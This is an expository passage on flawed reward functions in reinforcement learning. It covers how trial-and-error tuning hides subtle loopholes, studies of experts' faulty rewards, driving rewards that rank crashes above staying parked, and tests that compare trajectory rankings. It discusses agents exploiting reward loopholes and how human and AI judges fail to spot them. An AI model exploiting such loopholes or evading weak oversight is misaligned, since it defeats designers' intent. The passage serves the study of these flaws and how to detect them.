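The value 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Few people will watch 350 laps. An observer who watches one lap from each agent and picks the faster as the better driver will be wrong about 42 percent of the time.

Smaller flaws are much harder to detect. The previous section showed that halving the penalty for leaving the centre cuts the loss to a quarter, from 1.5 s to 0.375 s. The required number of laps grows with 1/δ², so it rises sixteenfold, to about 2,800 in each group.

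This many laps may be easy to run in a simulator. Designers can also reduce the number by starting both agents in identical conditions and comparing them lap by lap, which removes the variation they share. But the second group of laps has to come from a better policy, which a simulator can't supply, and a team that already had one would have little need for the test. If the team knew that the best average was 54 s, 88 laps from the flawed agent would be enough, but for most tasks nobody knows that figure.

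The team could train a second agent on a different reward and compare the two, but it would first have to guess which part of the reward to change. It would also have to train many agents on each reward, since two training runs with the same reward can produce quite different policies.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

Despite these difficulties, designers settle on most reward functions by watching the trained agent. In the usual process, as Knox describes it, they write a candidate reward, choose a learning algorithm to test it with and train a policy. If the policy isn't right, they change the reward and start again.

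All eight driving papers whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues used some version of this. The researchers typically wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. The habit extends beyond driving. Booth, Knox and other colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

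Knox and colleagues found no blatant, catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suggest that trial and error may be the reason, since designers would notice such a loophole and adjust the reward to remove it. Designers would have no reason to adjust the reward if a loophole left the agent looking competent. If the suggestion is right, any loopholes that remain in the soundest-looking published rewards are subtle. This is only a conjecture, because nobody has counted the loopholes in a set of rewards before and after tuning.

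Knox and colleagues also object in principle to adjusting a reward function until the learning algorithm does well, because the reward function defines the problem and designers are changing it to suit one solution. This approach can also miss loopholes. Designers test many candidate rewards in short training runs, and Knox and colleagues suspect that they then train the final agent for longer. A test that lasts a day will not reveal a loophole that takes the agent a week to discover.

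### Rewards that suit only one learner

Until recently, hardly anyone had examined how trial and error affects a reward function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) did so using Hungry-Thirsty, a task that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. An agent moves around a small grid with some internal walls. One corner, chosen at random, has food and another has water. At each of 200 steps the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate at the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

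The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent therefore eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

The designed reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers describe it completely. In the order used by Booth and colleagues, they are the rewards for being

- hungry and thirsty
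- hungry but not thirsty
- thirsty but not hungry
- neither hungry nor thirsty.

The true objective in this notation is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer can add shaping by also rewarding the agent for having drunk, since it has to drink before it can eat.

Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward can be overfit, a term from ordinary machine learning for a model that does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. They call a combination of learning algorithm, settings and environment a learning context. Write M(r, C) for the average true score of agents trained with reward r in a set of contexts C. A reward r₁ is overfit to a few contexts C₁, taken from a larger collection C, if some other reward r₂ exists with

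M(r₁, C₁) > M(r₂, C₁) but M(r₁, C) < M(r₂, C).

In other words, r₁ wins in the contexts where the designer tried it and loses in general.

For the first experiments, they let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded some combinations that obviously misstate the task, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one using Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. An agent's score was the number of steps it spent without hunger over its entire training, which lasted 2,000 episodes of 200 steps each.

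Some rewards worked well in one context and very badly in another. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] led to average scores of about 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99. These ranges come from 1,000 further training runs that Booth and colleagues did to make sure the difference was not luck.

They then compared entire rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across changes in discount factor and learning rate, tau was between 0.04 and 0.12. Even at 0.12, a reward that ranks above another in one context has only roughly a 56 percent chance of ranking above it in the other.

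Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The test compared four algorithms, Q-learning and the neural-network-based A2C, DDQN and PPO, by training agents on 107 rewards that human experts had written. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true objective itself, with no shaping.

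These numbers probably overstate somewhat how much the rankings disagree. The rankings use ten runs per reward, and random variation between runs pulls tau towards zero. The score also covers the whole of training, so it measures how fast an agent learns as well as how good it becomes. Even so, the experiment undermines an assumption behind trial and error, that an agent's success is evidence about its reward. Much of that success reflects how well the reward works with one algorithm and its settings.

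### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues next asked 30 people from four American research universities to solve Hungry-Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and had to train at least three agents. They talked aloud while they worked. Each received $40, plus another $10 if their final agent was among the ten best.

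Ninety-seven percent of them shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone. They each tried about four different rewards.

To judge each reward, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, a method that computes the best policy for a given reward almost exactly. A reward passed if its best policy scored as well on the true objective as any policy could. Because no learning takes place, a poor policy points to a flawed reward rather than a weak learner. This method is feasible on a grid of 16 or 36 squares but infeasible for a car in a city.

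Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, as far apart as the walls allowed. So 53 percent of the participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task, and at least 11 had written one that worked in the easy layout but failed in the hard one. The notebook placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained only a few agents might never have seen the hard layout.

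One participant's reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. The agent earns 0.5 per step for standing at the water, hungry but not thirsty, and 1 per step for eating. A rough calculation shows why distance matters. Thirst arrives after ten steps on average, so an agent that reaches the food can expect to eat for about ten steps and earn about 5 more than it would by waiting at the water. It then has to walk back thirsty, earning 0.55 less per step than if it had waited. In the easiest layout, the walk takes three steps and the agent loses 1.65, so the trip is well worth making. In the hardest, the walk takes nine steps and the agent loses 4.95, which cancels almost all of the gain. More than half the time, the agent also becomes thirsty before it finishes the longer route and gains nothing from the trip. The best policy under this reward in the hardest layout is therefore to stay at the water and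 go hungry.

Not all of these loopholes have subtle effects, since an agent that never eats is obviously failing once somebody sees it. The test also counted any shortfall, large or small, as a failure. The study shows how easily people can miss a flaw even when they know the field, are trying to win a prize and are watching their agents in a world of at most 36 squares.

The other headline figure, that 68 percent of experts overfit their rewards, is based on a narrower group, the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 overfit. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN, and counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 points with any of the three. One participant dropped a reward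 that averaged about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that averaged about 1,000. This test is looser than the formal definition, because a discarded reward had to win with only one algorithm, and 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is only 4 steps without hunger per episode.

### Scoring steps instead of sums

Recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest why so many rewards failed. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants designed their rewards by asking how good each state was. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and deserved a 1, that being both was worst and deserved a −1, and that thirst was worse than hunger. The resulting reward, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], ranks the four conditions sensibly, but the best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever.

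The mistake is to score states one at a time, when a learning algorithm adds up the rewards along a whole trajectory. A score of 0.3 may express the judgement that hunger without thirst is tolerable, but the agent can collect that reward at every step it stays in that state, and it risks losing the reward if it walks to the food. To anticipate this, a designer has to consider how often the agent could visit each state and how much reward those visits would add up to. Only about 30 percent of the participants mentioned anything of the kind. One of them, the person who submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], correctly observed that a positive reward at the water might keep the agent from looking for food.

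Knox and Stone had earlier found the same short-sightedness in untrained people who gave feedback to a learning agent. This is a problem for anyone who relies on observation, because a person watching an agent also tends to judge moment by moment. Standing at the water, sitting in the middle of the lane and braking early all look reasonable at any instant, and the lost performance shows only in the total.

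The study covers one small task with a known true objective, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply to tasks where nobody can write down the objective.

### Letting language models do the watching

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to automate the trial and error of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published systems that do this on simulated robot tasks. In each system, a language model writes several reward functions as computer code. The system trains a policy on each, evaluates the results and gives feedback to the model, which writes improved versions. The paper also tests 30 design choices for such systems, such as how much of the earlier history to include in the instructions, and only four clearly helped.

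The paper tests whether repeated revision brings a reward closer to the one human designers supplied with each task. It measures the distance between two rewards with a method from Gleave and colleagues that ignores differences of scale and harmless shaping. In four systems, one of them from outside the main comparison, five rounds of revision made little difference to this distance. Across 40 combinations of system and task, covering ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Rewards closer to the supplied one did not lead to better scores either. The search thus produced better policies without converging on the supplied reward, as one would expect if many different rewards can lead to similar behaviour. The revised rewards were not necessarily worse, since the supplied rewards have flaws of their own.

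The paper also tests observation directly. Two of its authors watched 257 video clips of trained robots, without knowing which system had produced them, and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the measured scores varied widely.

| Simulated tasks | Correlation between human ratings and scores |
|---|---|
| Robot arm moving objects (Meta-World) | 0.78 |
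| Simple walking and balancing robots (MuJoCo) | 0.57 |
| Robots assisting a patient (Assistax) | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 |

People can see whether a robot arm has opened a drawer, but they have trouble judging speed or contact force. In one clip, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, both involved in the research, so the exact figures from their ratings deserve little weight, but the differences between kinds of task are plausible.

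Some of the systems use an AI model instead of a person as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, human ratings differed from the measured scores by about 0.23 on average, whatever the quality of the policy. The AI judge was about as accurate as the humans on poor policies, but its average error rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that accuracy matters most when telling a good policy from a very good one, and that this weakness could limit what such systems achieve. Detecting a subtle loophole requires the same distinction. The problem may be worse when the agent is itself a language model that can give plausible reasons for what it does, as a later section discusses.

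A strong learning algorithm can also hide a flaw. The researchers trained their simpler robots with a weaker algorithm because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, so the differences between rewards disappear. A designer who tests a powerful learner on easy tasks may therefore conclude that a flawed reward is fine.

Watching the trained agent is still good enough to pick out better rewards from a batch that includes poor ones, though it gets less reliable as the candidates improve. One of the two new systems in the paper chose its rewards using an AI model's ratings of the trained policies. It never had access to the benchmark scores, yet it came second overall among the eight systems compared.

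### When watching does help

Observers readily notice behaviour that is strange in itself. In the humanoid tasks, nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the target return under the supplied reward, and the human raters found all nine unnatural. To confirm that the supplied reward was at fault, the researchers scripted one robot to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place. Both earned comparable returns, so no one could have detected the flaw from the benchmark's numbers alone.

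Watching the agent is also more informative when the tests differ from one another. A designer who had deliberately placed the food and water in opposite corners would have caught most of the faulty rewards in the Hungry-Thirsty study. A method developed by He and Dragan (2021) searches for environments in which a designed reward leads to the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer.

An observer who already suspects a flaw may find even a subtle loophole by watching the agent. Knox and colleagues advise designers who see a pattern they dislike to ask whether the reward encourages it. Jaritz and colleagues identified the pull towards the centre of the track this way, by connecting a habit of their cars with a term in their formula. The method depends on someone disliking the habit.

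Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. Designers may tune a shaping reward by watching the agent, provided that they keep it separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution method, not the problem. They may also change the true reward if watching the agent helps them understand what they want. For example, the designers of the hard-braking car in the previous section could add a term for passenger comfort after seeing it drive.

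Suppose a car keeps scraping the guard rail, and its designers add a penalty for distance from the centre of the road, which nobody involved cares about for its own sake. If the penalty goes into the true reward, the scraping will probably stop and the car will look better to everyone who watches it, but the reward will have a new subtle loophole. Under the rule Knox and colleagues propose, the designers would penalise the damage from scraping in the true reward and put any guidance about the centre of the road in a separate function.

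## Comparing the reward's ranking of outcomes with people's

Better behaviour may never appear in training, but a designer can still describe it and calculate what it would earn. Knox and colleagues base a test on this that needs no trained agent. The designer chooses two trajectories that people clearly rank, works out the designed return of each and checks that the better trajectory has the higher return. If people rank B above A, then

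G(A) < G(B)

should hold, where G is the return counted by the designed reward.

Most people can say at once which of two very different drives is better, even though few could score a hundred drives consistently. The ranking can come from one person or from a process that settles differences between many people, such as writing regulations. Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023), in the journal version of the driving study, point out that designers can also apply the test to a reward function learned from data.

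Knox calls this comparison the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward. His lecture slides illustrate it with two five-step episodes. In one, a car makes progress for four steps, with a reward of +1 for each, and then crashes, with a reward of −1, so its return is +3. In the other, the car stays parked and its return is 0. The reward function therefore ranks the crash above staying parked.

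The car is rewarded for progress at every step but penalized for the crash only once. A penalty of 5 would rank these two drives correctly, but the ranking would be wrong again for a drive with ten steps of progress before the crash.

A single disagreement proves that the reward has a flaw, but doesn't show how much the flaw lowers performance. Suppose a completed drive has eight steps and returns 8. An agent that can drive safely will complete the route, because 8 is more than 3, and the wrong ranking does no harm. On an icy night when every attempt ends in a crash halfway, the same agent will set out anyway. Knox and colleagues suggest treating a disagreement as serious when people strongly prefer one of the two trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, object that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and propose a score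 over many pairs, which a later section describes.

Occasionally, no choice of reward values reproduces people's ranking of outcomes. Littman, Precup, Singh and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some rankings of trajectories do not fit any reward that depends only on the current step. For example, people may want a delivery robot to ring at the front door or the back door, but not at both. If ringing at either door earns a reward, ringing at both earns more, unless the state records whether the robot has already rung.

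### Nine driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied the test to published rewards for autonomous driving. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time steps and conditions for ending a run, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They could do the calculation for every paper except one, in which a collision appears to be impossible.

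"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The paper presumes that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer to leave the car parked. Under seven of the nine reward functions, the crash has the higher return.

| Driving task and year | Crash halfway | Parked | Complete trip |
|---|---|---|---|
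| Town driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Rally game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Highway driving, 2019 | about 670 | 0 | about 1,360 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving along a precomputed path, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
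| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | about −2,340 | −120 | −31 |

The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row mean anything. The last two rows are the rewards that pass.

The failures come from collision penalties that are tiny compared with the reward for driving. The 2017 reward, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 for each metre of progress. It deducts 0.00002 for damage that destroys the car, the same amount it gives for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The highway reward deducts 10 for a collision, and Knox and colleagues estimate that a car at 80 km/h gains 10 in a third of a second.

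These penalties did not necessarily produce reckless cars, because a crash ends the run and the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. In every row, a complete trip returns more than a crash, so an agent that can drive safely earns more by doing so. The wrong ranking matters when the agent has to choose between driving dangerously and not driving.

The returns are estimates based on assumptions by Knox and colleagues, such as a route of 1 km where they had no better information and no needless penalties before the crash. They expected the qualitative results to hold under other assumptions, and most of the seven failures have a wide margin. The 2020 reward with a motion planner may be an exception. Its parked car has such a low return mainly because it stays below a desired speed of 60 km/h for six minutes, but in that system the agent adjusts the desired speed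 itself. If a parked agent lowered it to nearly zero, the same formula would give a return of about +2,290, because the car also earns reward for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Parking would then correctly rank above the crash, but it would also wrongly rank above a complete trip.

Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the other nine papers, but from reading them they expected a similar proportion of failures. They made an exception for the rally reward of Jaritz and colleagues, which they would not judge by real-world safety standards because it is for a video game. In a race, a driver who crashes halfway may well have done better than one who never starts. All ten closely studied papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the count may not hold for current rewards.

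### Indifference points

A reward function can rank a crash below staying parked and still reward driving that is far too risky. Every trip carries some chance of a crash, so Knox and colleagues also compare a certain outcome with a gamble.

They start from the continuity axiom of utility theory. Suppose a rational agent ranks C above B and B above A. The axiom holds that there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having B for certain and taking a gamble that leads to C with probability p and to A otherwise. For a reward function, indifference means equal expected return:

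G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A).

Solving for p gives

p = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(A)].

This probability is the indifference point. B should be an outcome the agent can guarantee, usually by doing nothing, while A and C are the failure and success of a risky alternative. In a video game, B could be finishing a level immediately, C finishing it after collecting extra points, and A running out of time while looking for them. The designer compares the reward's indifference point with the risk people would accept.

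In a driving example from Knox's slides, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. These numbers rank the three outcomes as people would. If p is the probability of a successful trip and every other trip ends in a crash, driving has a higher expected return than parking when 10p − 50(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 5/6. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours driving it over leaving it parked, although hardly anyone would be willing to ride in it.

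To make such figures easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert them into kilometres per collision. At the indifference point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every trip that ends in a crash, and the crash comes halfway along the route. The distance per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

With p = 5/6 and a 10 km route, this is (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km per collision. Multiplying all three returns by the same positive number does not change the result, so designers can compare rewards with very different scales.

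### Less cautious than a drunk teenager

Only the last two rewards in the table have an indifference point for this gamble. Under the other seven, even a car that crashes on every trip gets a higher reward than a parked one.

For the intersection reward, p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The route is only about 20 m long, so the indifference point corresponds to a collision every 0.11 km. The crowd reward is stricter. Knox and colleagues calculate p = 0.962 on a route of 40 m, or 1.02 km per collision. (They print −516 as its crash return, but both the reward formula and their value of p lead to about −2,340.)

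For comparison, they used the distances American drivers cover between police-reported collisions. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the worst record of any age group, and those aged 50 to 60 had the best. They also roughly estimated the record of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the teenage crash risk by 37, a published multiplier for people over the usual American alcohol limit. Since American law allows teenagers to drive but forbids drunk driving, these figures give very rough bounds on the risk American society accepts.

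Even the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, would rank driving above parking for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. That ratio implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km between collisions and a sober one 75,000 km.

The comparison is rough because police reports omit many minor bumps that a simulator would count as collisions. Very short routes also lower the figures. With the same p on a 10 km route, the crowd reward's indifference point would be 256 km per collision instead of 1.02 km, still far below 2,000 km.

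Indifference points can also expose flaws that are too subtle to notice by watching the agent. Suppose people want at least 100,000 km between collisions, but the reward's indifference point is 10,000 km. The collision penalty is too small, so an agent may drive slightly faster or follow other cars slightly more closely than people want. An agent that crashed once every 10,000 km on average would still complete a 1,000 km test drive without a collision about nine times in ten. A designer could instead find the error by calculating three returns.

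### The car that refuses to move

Researchers may have a practical reason for setting low collision penalties. If the penalty is too high, an agent that still drives badly may learn to stay parked, and then it never improves.

A calculation supports the objection. Suppose a designer keeps the returns of 10 for success and 0 for parking on the 10 km route, and wants an indifference point of 75,000 km per collision. A crash must then return −74,995. A learner that crashes on only one trip in a thousand has an expected return of about −65 per trip, so it gets a higher return by staying parked, even though it already drives fairly well.

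Knox and colleagues reply that designers can avoid the trap by starting from a reasonably good policy or by using explicit, carefully controlled reward shaping. They also argue that no lenient penalty can suit the whole of training. If a crash returns −5, a beginner that crashes on half its trips earns 2.5 on average and keeps practising. But the indifference point is then only 10 km per collision, much too low for a fully trained car. The designer would have to keep raising the penalty as the learner improved, and Knox and colleagues object to changing the true reward to suit the learner.

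Knox and colleagues propose setting the true reward to match the risk people accept and making the leniency temporary. Training would begin with a small weight on collisions and raise it gradually to its full value. From then on, the agent would learn from the true reward, with its ranking of outcomes intact. They leave it to future work to show that agents can learn to drive this way.

### What the learning algorithm changes

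The test applies to the reward function as the designer wrote it, but learning algorithms sometimes change the rewards. Knox warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range, and gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If an algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision's reward becomes −1 and the reward for arriving stays at +1. If parking has a reward of 0, the probability of arriving at which driving and parking have the same expected reward falls from 0.999999 to 0.5.

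Discounting can have a similar effect. Knox and colleagues calculated all their returns without discounting, as is usual for tasks with a definite end, but nearly all the papers they studied discounted future rewards during learning. Knox works out that with a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value, and one 46 seconds away for a hundredth.

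A car that makes progress before it crashes therefore gets the reward early and the penalty late. With the crash penalty raised to 10, Knox's drive with four steps of progress returns 4 − 10 = −6 without discounting and ranks below parking. If each step lasts seven seconds, the discounting above halves the value of a reward with every step. The progress is then worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 and the crash penalty shrinks to 0.625, so the drive returns +1.25 and ranks above parking. A designer can catch this by repeating the test with the clipped or discounted rewards that the algorithm uses.

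### Pairs that can expose a subtle loophole

Almost everyone would agree on how to rank the crashed car and the parked car, so they are a convenient pair to compare, but a reward can rank them correctly and still have a subtle loophole. In the earlier lap example, the reward falls by 4 for each metre between the racing car and the centre of the track. With large penalties for crashing and failing to finish, that reward would pass any test that compares a completed lap with a wreck or a parked car. It also correctly ranks a lap half a metre from the centre above one in the centre. However, it ranks a 55.5 s lap at 0.75 m from the centre above a faster 54 s lap on the racing line.

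A designer looking for small flaws needs pairs of trajectories that are very close in true quality, because the designed reward can misrank two trajectories only if they differ less in true quality than in the extra term that causes the flaw. If the centre penalty is 2 per metre, the reward never misranks two laps more than 1.5 s apart, as long as both cars stay between the centre and the racing line. If the penalty is 0.2 per metre, the reward can misrank only laps within 0.015 s of each other.

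The two outcomes must also differ in the behaviour that the flaw affects. If two laps keep the same distance from the centre and one is slower because of late braking, the reward ranks them correctly however large the centre penalty is. A designer who suspects a particular habit can construct a suitable pair by altering an observed run, as the next section explains. Without a suspicion, it is hard to know which of the many close pairs to try.

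People are probably also least certain about close pairs. For example, no measurement can settle whether a 22-minute trip is better than a 20-minute trip with two episodes of hard braking. Two passengers may disagree, and one passenger may answer differently the next day. If the designed reward conflicts with a hesitant answer, either could be wrong.

People's answers can also depend on whether designers show them short clips or complete drives. Knox (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, reports that people's choices between short clips depend less on the total reward in each than on its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best decisions available. A viewer may thus prefer a clip of skilful driving in heavy traffic to one of careless driving on an empty road, even though the second car travels farther. A correct reward for progress would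 give the second clip the higher total, so the disagreement would not prove that the reward is flawed. Comparing complete drives that begin in the same situation largely avoids this problem.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose having a program choose the pairs. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measured outcomes, such as travel time and cost. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the program generates the next pair so that either answer will rule out about half of the remaining combinations. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes.

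With only two outcomes, the method repeatedly halves a range of possible values. Suppose the designer knows that avoiding one hard braking is worth between 0 and 16 minutes to a passenger. The program asks whether the passenger would prefer a smooth trip of 30 minutes or a trip of 22 minutes with one hard braking. If the passenger chooses the smooth trip, the value is above 8 minutes, and the next question tests 12. Four answers narrow the range to one minute. If the designed reward implies a value outside that range, it conflicts with at least one answer.

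Because the trips are hypothetical, the program can round the figures or choose situations that people find familiar. But Shi and Knox report no experiments and assume that people answer consistently. Consistency becomes harder as the range narrows, because each new question is closer to the point where the passenger has no preference. Someone whose true value is 8.5 minutes could easily get the first question wrong. Even if the other answers were right, the program's estimate would then fall between 7 and 8 minutes, and a designed reward that implied 7.5 would appear correct. A one-minute error may not matter much to the passenger, but the close pairs were meant to find flaws of that size.

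## Editing an observed trajectory to test a suspected flaw

A designer who suspects a particular habit can build a pair of trajectories for the ranking test out of the agent's own behaviour. Knox and colleagues recommend this as more rigorous than merely reflecting on whether the reward encourages the habit. It takes four steps:

1. Take an observed trajectory that contains the suspect behaviour.
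2. Change it as little as possible so that it no longer contains that behaviour.
3. Estimate the designed return of both trajectories.
4. Compare the returns. If the trajectory that people consider worse has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

### Editing a lap

In the lap example, with a penalty of 4 for each metre from the centre, the car stays 0.75 m out. A designer who thinks the car keeps too close to the centre can edit one of its laps to follow the racing line, 1.5 m out.

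| | Distance from centre | Lap time | Centre charge | Designed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed lap | 0.75 m | 55.5 s | 3 | −58.5 |
| Edited lap | 1.5 m | 54 s | 6 | −60 |

Moving out makes the edited lap 1.5 s faster, which adds 1.5 to the designed return, but it also increases the penalty by 3. The edited lap's return is therefore 1.5 lower, so the slower lap scores higher because of the penalty term.

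The designer doesn't need to know the ideal line. A lap at 1 m takes 54.7 s and returns −58.7, so it too is faster than the observed lap but scores lower. A perfectly trained car already drives the lap with the highest designed return, so no possible edit scores higher, and the designer only has to check whether people prefer one.

A small edit suits subtle loopholes because the original and edited trajectories tend to be close in quality and differ in the suspect behaviour. Comparing them also gives some idea of how serious the flaw is. If the car could really drive the edited lap, the best available policy is at least that good, so the car is losing at least 1.5 s per lap. An arbitrary pair of trajectories gives no such minimum, because the agent may never produce either of them.

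### Learner failure or reward failure

The same comparison can be used to distinguish a weak learner from a flawed reward. Suppose a car rewarded only for lap time also laps in 55.5 s at 0.75 m. Its observed lap has a return of −55.5, and the edited lap has a return of −54. The edited lap is faster and has the higher designed return, so the learner failed to find it, and more training may help. With the centre penalty, the edited lap has the lower return, so better training would not lead the car to that lap.

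Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and applies it to any system that searches for the output with the highest score. In one example, a speech recogniser transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". If the correct sentence has the higher score, the search failed to find it; otherwise, the scoring function is at fault.

Ng's reinforcement learning example is a helicopter that has to land with its engine off. The learned landings are bumpier and seem less safe than a human pilot's, so the designer compares the returns that a human landing and a learned one receive under the designed reward function. The human landing only has to be better than the agent's, not the best possible. For the speech recogniser, Ng recommends repeating the comparison over many errors. If the scoring function causes 95 percent of them, a perfect search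 algorithm would remove only about 5 percent.

The flaw can also be in the simulator. In the lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng first checks whether the learned controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality. If so, the simulator needs work. If the controller also flies badly in simulation, Ng compares its cost-function value with the human pilot's.

In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) uses an agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of +10. The nearest pit is four steps away and normally gives −10, and all other steps give −0.1. Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5 in one experiment and +20 in another. In both, the trained agent ended in a pit in all ten runs.

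With the agent's discount factor of 0.95, the route to the goal has a return of 6.38. When the pit's reward is 5, the route to the pit has a return of about 4.0, so the agent missed a better route. The pit is closer and ends the run, so the agent rarely got far enough to discover the goal. When the pit's reward is 20, the route to it has a return of 16.86, and the agent has correctly optimised a bad reward. The pit becomes the better destination when its reward passes 7.774. Jueng admits first misreading the +5 experiment as reward hacking.

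As with the ranking test, the designer should discount the returns if the learning algorithm does. Suppose the reward for reaching the pit were 8.5. Without discounting, the route to the pit would return 8.2 and the route to the goal 9.3, which would suggest that the learner is at fault. With discounting, the pit route returns 7.0 and the goal route 6.38, so the learner is correct to prefer the pit, and the fault lies in the combination of reward and discount factor.

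The reward can still be flawed when the test shows that the learner is at fault. With the original penalty of 10 for the pit, the same algorithm learns to reach the goal, so the designer could fix the +5 agent by correcting the reward or by improving its exploration. Both faults can also occur together. Suppose a half-trained racing car with the centre charge still drives only 0.25 m from the centre, with a lap time of 58.2 s and a designed return of −59.2. Editing the distance to 0.75 m raises the return to −58.5, which indicates a fault in the learner. Editing it to 1.5 m instead lowers the return to −60, which indicates a fault in the reward. Both conclusions are correct, since the car loses 2.7 s to incomplete learning and another 1.5 s to the flawed reward.

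### How an edit can mislead

An edited trajectory may be physically impossible. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, give the example of a car that crashes into another vehicle on a highway. The car would have avoided the crash in either adjacent lane, but another vehicle was blocking the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. An edit that simply places the car in the left lane describes something that could not have happened.

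An edit that produces an impossible trajectory can reverse the test's result. Suppose the designer of the racing car guesses that a lap on the racing line would take 52 s, which is faster than the car can manage. The designed return of this lap is −52 − 6 = −58, higher than the observed −58.5, so the designer wrongly blames the learner. Changing the agent's actions and simulating the result is safer than changing the recorded positions and times directly.

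An edit that changes more than one thing can also hide the flaw. Suppose the observed lap included a braking mistake that added 2 s, so that it took 57.5 s and returned −60.5. Moving the car to the racing line and removing the mistake gives a lap of 54 s and a return of −60. This lap scores higher than the observed one, so the designer may not notice the centre charge. If the designer moves the car but leaves the mistake in, the lap takes 56 s and returns −62, which exposes the charge. Removing only the mistake raises the return to −58.5, which correctly shows that the mistake is a learner failure.

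Small edits can have large effects later. A racing car that takes a better line through a bend leaves it faster and gains time on the next straight. If the designer stops the calculation at the end of the bend, the edited lap includes the penalty for moving away from the centre but not all of the time saved. The designer also has to decide how the car drives after the edit. Its old actions may not suit its new position and speed, and the trained policy will steer it back towards the centre.

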